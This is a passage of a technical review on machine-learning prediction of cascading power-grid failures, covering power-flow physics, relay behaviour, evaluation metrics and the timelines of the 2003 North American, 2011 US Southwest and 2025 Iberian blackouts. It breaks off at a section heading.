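# Predicting cascading failures in electricity grids with machine learning: methods, data needs and the limits of static snapshots

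## How one failure on a grid causes the next

A cascading failure in an electricity grid is a chain of outages in which each loss of equipment makes the next more likely. Most of the largest blackouts happen this way. A line fails, its power moves to other lines, and one of those overheats and disconnects. The outages continue until the cascade dies out, operators stop it, or a whole region loses power. Engineers have long studied cascades with physical simulations, but these are too slow for a control room to run live. More recently, researchers have trained machine-learning models to predict how a cascade will develop. *Machine Learning Applications in Cascading Failure Analysis in Power Systems* (Sami and Naeini, 2023) links this trend to new sensors and growing stores of grid data. Many of these models work from a snapshot, a description of the grid at one instant. Because a cascade unfolds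 over time, how well they can predict it depends heavily on how much of its course is already determined at that instant.

### Buses, branches and power flow

A transmission grid is a network whose nodes are called buses and whose links are called branches. A bus is a connection point where generators feed power in, customers draw it out, or lines meet. A branch is a line or transformer that joins two buses. The IEEE 118-bus system, a test grid common in research, has 118 buses and 186 branches. *PowerGraph* (Varbella, Amara and colleagues, 2024) presents a public dataset of cascades simulated on this grid and three others.

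*August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on the 2003 North American blackout, traces the difficulty of running a grid to two differences from road and water networks. First, electricity is expensive to store in bulk, so generators must produce it at the instant of use. Second, a grid has no affordable equivalent of valves to control where power flows. Power divides among all the paths open to it, in inverse proportion to their impedance (opposition to alternating current). Operators steer the flows mainly by turning generators up or down.

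The voltage at every bus swings back and forth 50 or 60 times a second. Two numbers describe the swing: its size (the voltage magnitude) and its timing relative to the other buses (the voltage angle). Power flow is the calculation of how much power each branch carries, given supply and demand at every bus. In the simplified linear form that Chatzivasileiadis (2018), in *Lecture Notes on Optimal Power Flow (OPF)*, derives, the flow from bus 1 to bus 2 is the difference in voltage angle divided by the reactance of the branch:

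P₁₂ = (δ₁ − δ₂) / x₁₂

Here P is the flow, δ is the voltage angle and x is the reactance, the part of impedance that comes from the magnetic and electric fields around the conductor. At each bus, the flows out minus the flows in must equal supply minus demand. That gives one linear equation per bus, and a computer solves them all in a single step.

When a line fails, the power it carried shifts to other lines almost at once, through physics alone, without anyone rerouting it. In a small example, three identical lines join three buses in a triangle. Each line has a reactance of 0.1 in the per-unit system, where a flow of 1.0 means 100 megawatts (MW). A generator at bus 1 supplies 90 MW to a town at bus 3, and bus 2 neither produces nor uses power. The path through bus 2 has twice the reactance of the direct line, so it carries half as much power, 30 MW compared with 60 MW. The voltage angle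 at bus 1 is then 0.06 radians ahead of the angle at bus 3. If the direct line fails while generation and demand stay the same, the path through bus 2 must carry all 90 MW, three times its earlier load, and the angle difference between buses 1 and 3 widens to 0.18 radians.

Engineers call the linear form "DC power flow", though it does not involve direct current. *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction* (2025) lists its three assumptions: lines have no resistance, every voltage magnitude stays at its nominal value, and angle differences are small enough for the sine of an angle to equal the angle. These are reasonable on a healthy transmission grid. *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (2019) points out that resistance on transmission grids is usually far below reactance and that angle differences rarely exceed 30 degrees. At 30 degrees,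 the error from treating the sine as equal to the angle is only about 5%. But Chatzivasileiadis warns against trusting the result once a system runs close to its limits, and a grid during a cascade is close to its limits or past them.

The full alternating-current form drops all three assumptions. For a line whose resistance is small enough to ignore, it reads:

P₁₂ = V₁V₂ sin(δ₁ − δ₂) / x₁₂

Q₁₂ = (V₁² − V₁V₂ cos(δ₁ − δ₂)) / x₁₂

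V is the voltage magnitude and Q is reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but sets the voltage. Equipment with magnetic fields, such as motors and transformers, absorbs reactive power, which lowers the voltage. Generators and capacitors supply it. Lines produce reactive power when lightly loaded and absorb a great deal of it when heavily loaded. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances when lines are heavily loaded, so a region short of it cannot easily import more.

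The sine term in the full equations limits how much power a line can transfer. Power peaks at V₁V₂/x when the angle difference reaches 90 degrees, and falls as the angle widens further. If the voltage at both ends drops to 0.9 of its nominal value, the limit falls by 19%. The linear equations have no such limit, so they return flows for any demand, including demands that no real grid could meet. The full equations are nonlinear, and a solver starts from a guess and refines it repeatedly, sometimes without finding a solution.

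### Ratings and relays

Current heats a conductor, and an overhead line that heats up stretches and sags. If it sags too near a tree, the current jumps across in a short circuit. A branch therefore has a thermal rating, the largest flow it can carry without overheating, and usually a second and higher rating for emergencies. Heating takes time. Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems*, describe it with a short equation in their simulator, COSMIC:

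rate of change of T = rF² − kT

T is the line's temperature above that of the surrounding air, F is the current, and r and k are constants for heating and cooling. These constants are set so that a line disconnects 60 seconds after its current jumps from its normal rating to its emergency rating.

A relay monitors current, voltage or frequency and automatically disconnects, or trips, equipment when the reading passes a set limit. Meyur (2022), in *Cascading Failures in Power Grids*, notes that real protection responds to measured impedance, voltage and current, whereas many studies of cascades assume that lines trip on overload alone. A distance relay, for instance, uses impedance, the ratio of voltage to current on its line. A low ratio normally means a short circuit nearby, but heavy current at low voltage also lowers the ratio, so the relay can trip a stressed but healthy line.

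Most relays also have a delay before they act. Some have a fixed delay and act only if the reading stays out of bounds throughout. Others act sooner the further the reading is beyond the limit. Song and colleagues show the effect on a nine-bus grid, where they removed one line at 10 seconds. At about 10.2 seconds the voltage at one bus fell below 0.92 of nominal, which started a half-second timer on a relay there. At 10.5 seconds a distance relay tripped a second line and split the grid in two. At 10.7 seconds the voltage at the bus had not recovered, and its relay cut off a quarter of the demand there to protect the rest. A timer at a neighbouring bus had started slightly later. The cut at the first bus raised the neighbouring bus's voltage before that timer ran out, so the second relay did not disconnect any customers.

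### What carries a cascade forward

In the triangle, one failure causes the next by overloading the remaining lines. If each line is rated at 80 MW, the failure of the direct line puts 90 MW on the detour, which then trips, and the town loses power. On a large grid, the displaced power spreads over many lines, and the cascade continues if any of them was already near its rating.

Voltage collapse begins with a shortage of reactive power. Heavily loaded lines absorb more of it, and the voltage drops. Delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current, which makes the lines absorb still more reactive power. Past a certain point, this cycle keeps lowering the voltage until relays disconnect customers or generators.

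The opposite fault, overvoltage, occurs when there is more reactive power than the grid can absorb. High voltage can damage insulation, so relays disconnect generators. If those generators were helping to hold the voltage down, it rises further. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 happened this way, and was the first of its kind in Europe according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators.

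Generators on one grid must also turn in step. A generator speeds up when the mechanical power driving it exceeds the electrical power it can deliver, and a short circuit or the loss of a line can suddenly cut that delivery. Its rotor angle then moves ahead of the others. If the angle passes the peak of the sine curve that relates power to angle, the electrical load holding the generator back weakens, and the generator loses synchronism. Relays disconnect it, or the grid splits into islands, each with too much or too little generation. In an island with too little, the frequency falls, and relays cut off blocks of customers to stop the fall.

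Relay misoperation is a failure of the protection itself. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (Barnes, Mate and Tabarez, 2021) attributes it to faulty hardware, bad wiring, wrong settings, unsuitable design and operator mistakes. Such a defect can go unnoticed until a nearby disturbance causes the relay to trip a healthy line when the grid is least able to lose it. *NERC MISOPS*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's analysis of North American records, found that unnecessary trips were by far the most common misoperation. It also cites the industry's view that misoperations have worsened most cascading outages.

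ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines the usual measure, the misoperation rate, as misoperations as a percentage of all protection operations. WECC, the reliability body for western North America, counted 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.3%. A large cascade involves many relay operations, and if each had an independent 4.3% risk of error, a run of 20 would include at least one error more often than not.

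Operator error also matters because the early part of a cascade is often slow enough for people to intervene. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, NERC, which sets reliability standards in North America, found the same human failings in the blackouts of 1965, 1996 and 2003: operators could not see what was happening on their system, ran it outside known safe limits, communicated poorly, or had too little training to recognise an emergency. Sami and Naeini add that timely action, such as deliberately cutting some demand, could have made recent blackouts much smaller.

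Linear power flow can represent little on this list besides overload. Song and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing COSMIC, which includes voltages, generator motion and relay timers, with a linear simulator on 336 pairs of initial outages that earlier work had tied to large cascades. For each pair, they divided the number of branches that failed in both simulations by the number that failed in either. This ratio averaged 0.19. It was low partly because the linear cascades were longer, averaging about 27 branch outages against fewer than 8 in COSMIC. Over the first ten branch outages, the average ratio rose to 0.35. Song and colleagues conclude that the two models largely agree early on and diverge later. Their results clearly show the divergence, but an overlap of about a third is weak evidence of early agreement.

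### The N-1 rule and the number of combinations

Since any component can fail at any moment, operators run the grid so that it would survive the loss of any single one. Under this N-1 rule, a system of N components must stay secure with N − 1. After a failure, the North American policy that the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force describes gave operators at most 30 minutes to restore the system's ability to withstand another. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* made the rule law in the European Union.

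The N-1 rule reduces how much power a network can deliver, as the triangle example shows. With all three lines in service and rated at 80 MW each, the network could deliver 120 MW, because two thirds of that, or 80 MW, would take the direct line. Under the rule, the operator must limit delivery to 80 MW, the most that either path could carry alone.

The rule does not cover the loss of several components at once. Storms and sabotage can cause such losses, and so can a hidden relay defect that turns one outage into two. In a few areas, such as dense cities, operators run the grid to withstand two simultaneous losses. To guard against more, they would have to check every set of k components, and the number of sets grows very fast as k increases. The table gives the number of sets for the 186 branches of the 118-bus grid, and the computing time if we assume, for illustration, that each check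 takes a hundredth of a second.

| Branches lost together (k) | Number of sets | Time at 0.01 s per set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186 | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 17,205 | 3 minutes |
| 3 | 1,055,240 | 3 hours |
| 4 | 48,277,230 | 5.6 days |
| 5 | 1,757,291,172 | 203 days |

Checking all the triples takes three hours, but the results hold for only one pattern of supply and demand. That pattern changes within a quarter of an hour, and the checks must then be repeated. A grid with 186 branches is also small. In large systems, an exhaustive search is possible but slow for pairs of outages and intractable for larger combinations, according to *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (2019).

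That paper uses a sampling method called Random Chemistry. It starts from a large random set of outages that causes a blackout, draws smaller subsets until it finds one that still causes a blackout, and repeats this until only a few outages remain. On a model of the Polish grid, this was at least a hundred times faster than plain random sampling. The method finds many dangerous sets but cannot show that it has found them all. Another approach is to screen all the sets with a fast approximation, but *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) cautions that such approximations may lose accuracy when the grid is under stress, which is when the few critical sets matter most. A trained model can also make each check faster, but it doesn't reduce the number of sets.

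### Learning from examples

Supervised learning fits a mathematical function to examples with known answers. For cascades, each example pairs an input (the state of the grid and the initial outages) with a label, such as the demand not served, which is the customer demand that the cascade leaves without power. A training program gradually adjusts the function's many numbers, called weights, to bring its outputs closer to the labels. Researchers then test the function on examples kept out of training. Because real cascades are rare and their records mostly unavailable, the labels in PowerGraph come from a simulator. A model trained on them can at best reproduce the simulator's results, so it also leaves out whatever the simulator does.

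A graph neural network is a learned model built for networks. It holds a list of numbers for each node and updates that list from the lists of the node's neighbours, several times over. Researchers call one such update message passing. Designs vary, but a typical one is:

hᵢ(new) = σ( A hᵢ + Σⱼ B [hⱼ, eᵢⱼ] )

The model multiplies the current description hᵢ of bus i by a table of weights A. For each neighbouring bus j, it joins the description hⱼ to the description eᵢⱼ of the branch between them (such as its flow, reactance and rating), multiplies by a second table of weights B, and adds up the results over all the neighbours. It then applies σ, a nonlinear function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Every bus uses the same A and B, so the same model can run on grids of different shapes. To make a single prediction for the whole grid, Varbella and colleagues merge the final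 descriptions by taking the largest value in each position across all buses.

The scheme resembles power flow itself. Rearranged, the linear balance at a bus gives its angle as a weighted average of its neighbours' angles plus a term for local supply and demand:

δᵢ = (Pᵢ + Σⱼ δⱼ/xᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ (1/xᵢⱼ)

Fixing the angle at one reference bus and repeating this update at all the others makes the angles converge to the correct values, but a large grid needs many repetitions. Each round of message passing brings in information from only one branch further away. Varbella and colleagues tried one, two and three rounds and mostly got their best results with three, but losing a line can change flows much more than three branches away. Their inputs partly compensate for this. They leave out the lost branches but include the pre-outage flow on every remaining branch, which a conventional solver has already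 calculated for the whole grid.

### How researchers score a prediction

In most grid states, most outages do not lead to a cascade, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a model. If 100 of 10,000 test cases lead to a cascade, a model that always predicts "no cascade" is 99% accurate but misses all 100.

If a model raises an alarm in 80 of the 100 real cascades and 198 of the 9,900 harmless cases, its recall, the share of real cascades it detects, is 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Its specificity, the share of harmless cases in which it raises no alarm, is 9,702 out of 9,900, or 0.98. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and specificity, here 0.89. A model that never raises an alarm has a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

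Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The model raised 278 alarms and 80 were correct, so its precision is 0.29 and about seven in ten alarms are false. The balanced accuracy of 0.89 does not show this, and the gap between the two scores widens as cascades become rarer.

Models usually output a probability, and the user picks the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more cascades but generally raises more false alarms. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under it summarizes the trade-off in one number. A perfect model scores 1, while a model that ranks cases at random scores about the share of real cascades in the data, which is 0.01 in this example. The same area can therefore be poor on one dataset and impressive on another.

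When the target is a quantity, such as megawatts of demand not served, the usual score is R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value in each case, ŷ the predicted value and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect model scores 1. A model that gives the average every time scores 0, and one that does worse than the average scores below 0.

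## How fast real blackouts have unfolded

Investigators reconstruct the order of events in large blackouts from relay data, control-room recordings and simulations. Their timelines show that cascades seldom proceed at a constant speed. In the North American blackout of 2003, the second major line in the cascade failed 26 minutes after the first. Just over an hour into the cascade, six major lines tripped within 2.4 seconds. The cascade sped up because the cause of the outages changed from lines touching trees to whole regions falling out of step with each other.

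A stage is a period of a cascade in which one physical mechanism causes most of the outages. Each stage unfolds at its own speed. Stages differ from the numbered phases in official reports, which also cover a utility's computer failures, for example, or the state of the grid before the first outage. Deciding where one stage ends takes some judgement, because two mechanisms can operate at once in different parts of a grid.

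### North America, 14 August 2003

The 2003 cascade began around Cleveland, Ohio, in the network of the utility FirstEnergy. The main lines there run at 345 kilovolts (kV), and a denser network runs at 138 kV. At 15:05:41 a 345-kV line touched a tree and tripped while carrying only 44% of its rated load. A second line hit a tree at 15:32:03, at 88% of its rating, and a third at 15:41:35, at 93% of its emergency rating. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force blamed overgrown trees for all three, since none of the lines was hot enough to sag beyond its design limits. But each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The second loss raised the load on the third line from about 82% to 120% of its normal rating, and that line stayed in service for nearly ten more minutes.

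Power also shifted onto the 138-kV network. From 15:39, lines there overheated and sagged into objects below, and sixteen eventually failed. One carried 160 to 180% of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree.

Slow heating left time to act, but the longer operators waited, the more demand they would have had to cut. According to the Task Force's modelling, cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts (MW) around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have prevented the critical line trip at 16:05:57. Just before the trip, preventing it would have required cutting 1,500 MW. FirstEnergy did not cut any demand. Its alarm software had failed at 14:14, and its operators did not begin to understand the situation until about 15:42.

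Sammis-Star, which tripped at 16:05:57, was the first of the 345-kV lines to trip without a short circuit. It was carrying more than 120% of its rating at low voltage, and a distance relay disconnected it. Distance relays have several zones. Zone 1 covers most of the relay's own line and trips it without delay. Zone 3 reaches well past the end of the line as a backup for other relays, and trips the line only after one to two seconds. Its long reach makes it the zone that a heavy load can most easily set off.

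By 16:10:39, another thirteen important lines had tripped on zone 3 relays or on zone 2 relays with similar settings. The Task Force estimated that without these relay trips, each line might have stayed in service for as long as 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into an object, so relay settings largely explain the speed of this second stage. The grid still settled after each loss, but it had fewer paths left to carry power. When a line in western Ohio tripped at 16:09:06, the flow from Michigan into FirstEnergy's area jumped from 200 to 2,300 MW.

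The third stage began at 16:10:36, when the six lines across Michigan and northern Ohio tripped in quick succession. Cleveland and Detroit could now draw power from the rest of the grid only through Ontario. Within a second, the flow from Ontario into Michigan rose from between 250 and 350 MW to 3,700 MW. Relays on the lines between Pennsylvania and New York responded to the surge as if it were a short circuit and cut the Northeast off from the rest of the eastern grid. The new island had too little generation and broke into smaller ones, many of which blacked out. By 16:13, more than 500 generating units had tripped. Voltages also fell, but the Task Force concluded that loss of synchronism, not voltage collapse, drove this stage.

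The Task Force is not entirely consistent about when the last chance to stop the cascade passed. It rules out human or automatic intervention after 16:05:57, but it also suggests that automatic cuts in demand triggered by low voltage, which northeast Ohio had no system to make, might have limited the spread as late as 16:09.

### US Southwest, 8 September 2011

The US federal energy regulator and the reliability body investigated a blackout that took 11 minutes from the first outage to the last (FERC and NERC, 2012). It began when a technician in Arizona skipped a step while isolating equipment at a substation. An electric arc formed, and a 500-kV line carrying about 1,400 MW towards San Diego tripped within 43 milliseconds. Most of its power shifted immediately to Path 44, a group of five 230-kV lines that enter San Diego from the north. About 23% went through the lower-voltage networks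 in between.

An automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant would disconnect Path 44 if the combined current stayed above 8,000 amps. The table shows how that current changed as equipment failed elsewhere.

| Time | Event | Current on Path 44 (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | 500-kV line from Arizona trips | 5,900 |
| 15:27:49 | A generator in Mexico trips | 6,200 |
| 15:28:16 | Two transformers at Coachella Valley trip | 6,600 |
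| 15:32:10 | A third transformer, at Ramon, trips | Up to 7,800, then about 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 | Two transformers at Gila trip | 7,400 |
| 15:36:40 to 15:37:41 | More transformers and a power plant near Yuma trip | 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | A 161-kV line trips | 8,400 |
| 15:37:58 | Generators supplying 432 MW trip in Mexico | 9,500 |
| 15:38:02 | A line between San Diego's network and its eastern neighbour trips | 8,700 |
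| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme disconnects Path 44 | 0 |

The first stage lasted about ten minutes and consisted mostly of overloaded transformers tripping on timed relays. The load on the two Coachella Valley transformers jumped to 130% of their normal rating, just above their relay setting of 127%, and they tripped about 38 seconds later. The Ramon transformer lasted four minutes longer because its relay was mistakenly set at 207% of its normal rating. Its owner had intended 120%, at which it would have tripped almost immediately after the other two.

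The loss of the Ramon transformer caused voltage to collapse in one corner of the grid. Motors stalled and drew even more reactive power, and 444 MW of demand disconnected in about a minute and a half, nearly half of it in the first ten seconds. This fast collapse happened within a slower stage of the blackout.

Operators elsewhere acted as if they had more time. California's grid operator believed it had 30 minutes to bring Path 44 back within its ordinary limit, and called on generators that needed 10 to 20 minutes to start. Nobody was monitoring the 8,000-amp threshold. The Arizona utility expected to restore its line within minutes, but its operators did not know that the voltage angles at the two ends had drifted too far apart to reconnect it safely.

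San Diego's utility could have cut about 240 MW of demand in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody asked it to. FERC and NERC thought earlier action might have kept the San Onofre scheme from operating. Their figures suggest that this cut would have fallen slightly short. They equate the scheme's 8,000-amp threshold with 3,100 MW, so cutting 240 MW would have lowered the current by roughly 620 amps, from its final 8,700 to about 8,080.

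The second stage lasted 26 seconds, from when the current passed 8,000 amps until the San Onofre scheme acted. No operator could have responded in time. An automatic scheme meant to protect a single transformer further east made the overload worse by tripping the 432 MW of generation in Mexico. In the investigators' simulation, if that scheme had tripped only the line and left the generators running, the current would have settled at about 7,730 amps and San Diego would probably have kept its power.

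San Diego, Baja California and the Yuma area were now an island with far more demand than generation. The frequency fell rapidly, and relays cut off blocks of customers. In Baja California they removed 512 MW of demand within a second, but generators there supplying about 590 MW also tripped, which more than cancelled the benefit. The island's frequency briefly stopped falling at about 57.2 hertz (Hz), against a normal 60. Several San Diego generators had relays set to disconnect them at 57.3 Hz, and their loss pushed the frequency lower. The whole island had lost power by 15:38:38, 17 seconds after it formed.

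### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The slow part of the Iberian blackout came before the cascade, while the grid was still intact. There was no long run of overloaded lines. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a summary of its expert panel's factual report, describes two episodes in which power, voltage and frequency swung back and forth. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, with one swing about every 1.6 seconds (0.63 Hz), and mainly affected Spain and Portugal. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was a slower swing of 0.21 Hz between distant parts of the European grid.

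Operators damped the swings by switching on more lines in southern Spain, reducing exports to France and fixing the power on the direct-current link between the two countries. These steps also reduced the load on the lines, which then produced more reactive power and raised the voltage. The voltage remained within the permitted range. At 12:32:00 Spain's 400-kV grid was below 420 kV, against an upper limit of 435 kV, and there were no notable swings.

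Over the next 57 seconds, small wind and solar generators supplying 208 MW disconnected, and local networks began to draw about 317 MW more from the transmission grid. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) notes that the panel did not know why the draw increased. Rooftop solar may have tripped, or demand itself may have risen.

The large trips followed. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) divides them into three events:

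- At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of wind and solar generation.
- At 12:33:16, solar plants near Badajoz supplying 727 MW tripped.
- At 12:33:17, wind and solar plants supplying 928 MW tripped across five provinces.

An overvoltage relay on the 220-kV side of the Granada transformer caused the first of these events. The voltage on the 400-kV side was only 417.9 kV, so measurements on the main grid did not show a dangerous level. By the time of the Badajoz trips, the main grid voltage there had reached about 435 kV. The factual report, written with some data still missing, gave no cause for those trips or for most of the trips in the third event.

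Even so, the final report identifies an overvoltage cascade as the central mechanism. Each generator that tripped while absorbing reactive power pushed the voltage closer to the limits of relays at other plants. The loss of local generation also shifted power flows, so some transmission lines carried less power and produced more reactive power, which raised the voltage further.

A made-up example shows how a small voltage rise can disconnect several plants. Three solar plants each absorb 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power), and losing 100 megavars of absorption raises the voltage by 3 kV. The voltage is 434 kV, and the plants' relays trip at 435, 437 and 440 kV. A rise of 1 kV from any cause trips the first plant. Losing that plant raises the voltage to 438 kV, which trips the second, and losing the second raises it to 441 kV, which trips the third. The voltage ends at 444 kV with all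 three plants disconnected.

Other generators did little to stop the rise. Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output regardless of the voltage. They could not absorb more reactive power as the voltage climbed, and they absorbed less when their output fell quickly. Some conventional plants also provided less voltage control than the rules required.

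That left shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power when connected to the grid. Spanish operators switched them by hand and had disconnected some when the swings pulled the voltage down. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in service. Operators had 27 seconds between the Granada trip and the final separation, and ENTSO-E found that the processing required for manual switching kept them from connecting the remaining reactors in time.

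From 12:33:18 the voltage in southern Spain rose sharply and more generators tripped. A second later, Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. The alternating-current link to Morocco tripped at 12:33:20 and the alternating-current lines to France at 12:33:21. The direct-current link to France followed at 12:33:24, and the Iberian system collapsed. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication.

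Relays had been disconnecting customers since 12:33:19 to support the falling frequency, but cutting demand tends to make an overvoltage worse because it reduces the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power.

UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusions that ineffective voltage control was the key phenomenon and that Iberia would have lost synchronism even with much more inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to a change of speed. Some commentators blamed a shortage of inertia for the blackout.

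### How long people had to act

The table lists the stages of all three blackouts. The judgements in the last column follow the investigators' official findings where these exist. The table includes the oscillations in Spain, which came before the cascade, because they affected what followed.

| Stage | Mechanism | Duration | Could a person have acted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, 15:05:41 to 16:05:57 | Lines touch trees or sag into objects below | 60 minutes | Yes, by cutting demand |
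| 2003, 16:05:57 to 16:10:36 | Distance relays trip heavily loaded lines | Under 5 minutes | No |
| 2003, 16:10:36 to 16:13 | Loss of synchronism, then islands short of generation | About 2.5 minutes | No |
| 2011, 15:27:39 to 15:37:55 | Timed relays trip overloaded transformers; one local voltage collapse | About 10 minutes | Possibly, with a plan ready |
| 2011, 15:37:55 to 15:38:21 | Overload of the last major path into San Diego | 26 seconds | No |
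| 2011, 15:38:21 to 15:38:38 | Frequency collapse in an island | 17 seconds | No |
| 2025, 12:03 to 12:32 | Oscillations, then a higher voltage after the countermeasures | About 30 minutes | Yes, and operators did |
| 2025, 12:32:00 to 12:33:18 | Generators trip and the voltage rises | 78 seconds | No, manual switching was too slow |
| 2025, 12:33:18 to 12:33:24 | Voltage surge, loss of synchronism and frequency collapse | 6 seconds | No |

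All three blackouts sped up towards the end, but the first outages gave very different amounts of warning. In 2003 operators could still have prevented the wider collapse after losing three major lines. In 2025 operators had no comparable interval after the first large trip. More recent findings suggest that neither pattern is unique to these cases. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes a slower start, in which a broken wire tripped a 400-kV line and a drop in generation a couple of minutes later led to growing overloads. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that another ENTSO-E investigation found overvoltage had also caused a blackout in North Macedonia.

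In the two faster blackouts, the best time to act was before the first outage. In 2011, the Imperial Irrigation District owned the Coachella Valley transformers. Its software calculated, 44 minutes before the Arizona line tripped, that losing one transformer would push the other past its trip setting, but the operator was not watching that display. Cutting the load on the transformers then would have reduced the effect of losing the line. In 2025, operators had ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation and the first generator trips, but the voltage was within limits, so they had no obvious reason to use their remaining reactors.

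How often a control room updates its estimate of the grid's state therefore also matters. In 2003, FirstEnergy's computers estimated the state of its network every 30 minutes. At that interval, either of the later cascades could have started and finished between two updates. For the fastest stages, even a correct forecast would be of little use to an operator who has to switch equipment by hand. After the Iberian blackout, ENTSO-E's panel recommended modernising the automatic defence plans to account for fast changes in voltage.

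## How cascades are simulated

Researchers simulate cascades because large blackouts are too rare, and too different from one another, to show what each possible outage would do to a particular grid. Most simulators repeat a short calculation until no more equipment trips. They differ in which physical effects they calculate and in their rule for when a line trips, and both choices change how far a simulated cascade spreads.

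### The basic loop

A simulation starts from a working grid, usually one that satisfies the N-1 rule, and follows these steps:

1. Remove the trigger, meaning the outage or outages that start the cascade.
2. Check whether the grid has split into islands. In each island, adjust generation or cut demand until the two balance.
3. Recompute the power flow.
4. Trip every branch whose flow is over its limit.
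5. If anything tripped, go back to step 2. If not, stop and record the outages and the demand not served.

One pass through steps 2 to 4 is called a round. Simulators can balance generation and demand in step 2 in several ways. For example, in an island with 300 MW of generation and 400 MW of demand, a simulator may first raise the output of generators with spare capacity, then cut any demand that is still unmet.

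Suppose three parallel lines of equal reactance carry 240 MW from a power plant to a city, 80 MW each. Their ratings are 100, 110 and 130 MW. The trigger is the loss of the 100-MW line. In round 1, the other two lines carry 120 MW each, which overloads and trips the 110-MW line. In round 2, the last line carries all 240 MW and trips as well, and the city loses its whole supply. The two lines that survived the trigger failed even though their combined rating was exactly 240 MW, because power divides according to reactance, not rating.

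This variation changes only the rule in step 4. A line now trips at once above 120% of its rating, but between 95% and 120% it trips only after two rounds in that range, or three in a stricter variant. After the trigger, the 110-MW line is at 109% of its rating and the 130-MW line is at 92%, so neither trips at once. The cascade ends the same way but takes longer.

| Round | Trip at once above 100% | Two-round delay | Three-round delay |
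|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110-MW line trips | No trip | No trip |
| 2 | 130-MW line trips | 110-MW line trips | No trip |
| 3 | | 130-MW line trips | 110-MW line trips |
| 4 | | | 130-MW line trips |

The same physical cascade takes two, three or four rounds depending on the rule, so a round has no fixed length in seconds. The heating equation from COSMIC can give a rough estimate of the real times, assuming that each line trips at the temperature it would eventually reach at its rating and that its heating constant (1/k) is ten minutes. The 110-MW line then takes about 12.5 minutes to trip, and the 130-MW line, at 185% of its rating, trips just over a minute later. Under the simplest rule, each of these trips takes one round.

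Song and colleagues show an even sharper contrast in a simulated cascade on a 39-bus grid, where they removed two lines at 3 seconds. No relay acted until 54.78 seconds, because the current on the first line to trip kept swinging above and below its limit. Within the next second, five more lines tripped, relays cut demand at two buses, and the grid broke into three islands. Sami and Naeini write that cascades generally start slowly, escalate rapidly, and slow down once many components have failed. Counting rounds can show the escalation as more outages per round, but not how many minutes an operator would have had.

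### Steady-state and dynamic simulators

Steady-state simulators assume that the grid settles into a new balance after every trip, and they calculate only those balances. The simplest, such as OPA and DCSIMSEP, use linear power flow. Each round needs one quick calculation that reliably gives an answer, so researchers can run very large numbers of cases. However, these linear simulators can reproduce only a chain of overloads, not a voltage collapse or a cascade of overvoltage trips.

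Other steady-state simulators, including the Manchester model and Cascades, solve the full alternating-current equations, so they can detect voltages that are too low or too high. They still don't model the seconds between one steady state and the next, when generators may lose synchronism. Dai, Preece and Panteli (2022), in *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, point out that the solver sometimes finds no solution, and the researcher has to decide in advance what the simulator does then. The grid may have no stable state, or the solver may have started from a poor guess. Cutting demand until a solution appears gives a smaller blackout than counting the whole area as blacked out.

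Dynamic simulators such as COSMIC model how the grid changes over time. They solve differential equations for the speed, rotor angle and voltage control of each generator, together with the alternating-current power flow, and they run a timer for each relay. When a timer runs out, the simulator changes the network and continues. COSMIC's time steps range from 5 milliseconds when conditions are changing quickly to one second when they are steady.

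Simulating this much detail takes a long time. Dai and colleagues ran their own dynamic simulator on 1,000 double outages in a synthetic 200-bus grid. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, a desktop computer needed 14.8 hours, or about 53 seconds per case. They count more than two million double outages in a 2,000-bus grid. Simulating them all on that computer would take over three years, even if each case ran as fast as on the smaller grid.

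Longer time steps save some computing time but miss events. In the 200-bus tests, the average demand not served stayed at about 47.4 MW with steps between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds. With steps of 0.3 seconds it fell to 39.5 MW, because the simulator skipped some of the brief frequency drops that make relays cut demand. The largest blackouts still appeared, so the error was mostly in small and medium ones. Dai and colleagues expect that grids with less inertia, and simulations that include voltage dynamics, will need shorter steps. Their own dynamic simulator modelled frequency but not voltage instability.

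Dynamic simulation also needs data that grid operators often do not have or do not share, such as the settings of each generator's controllers. Some researchers compromise by using quasi-dynamic models, which use detailed dynamics for the fast parts of a cascade and steady-state calculations for slower changes such as the daily rise and fall of demand.

### How far simulators agree

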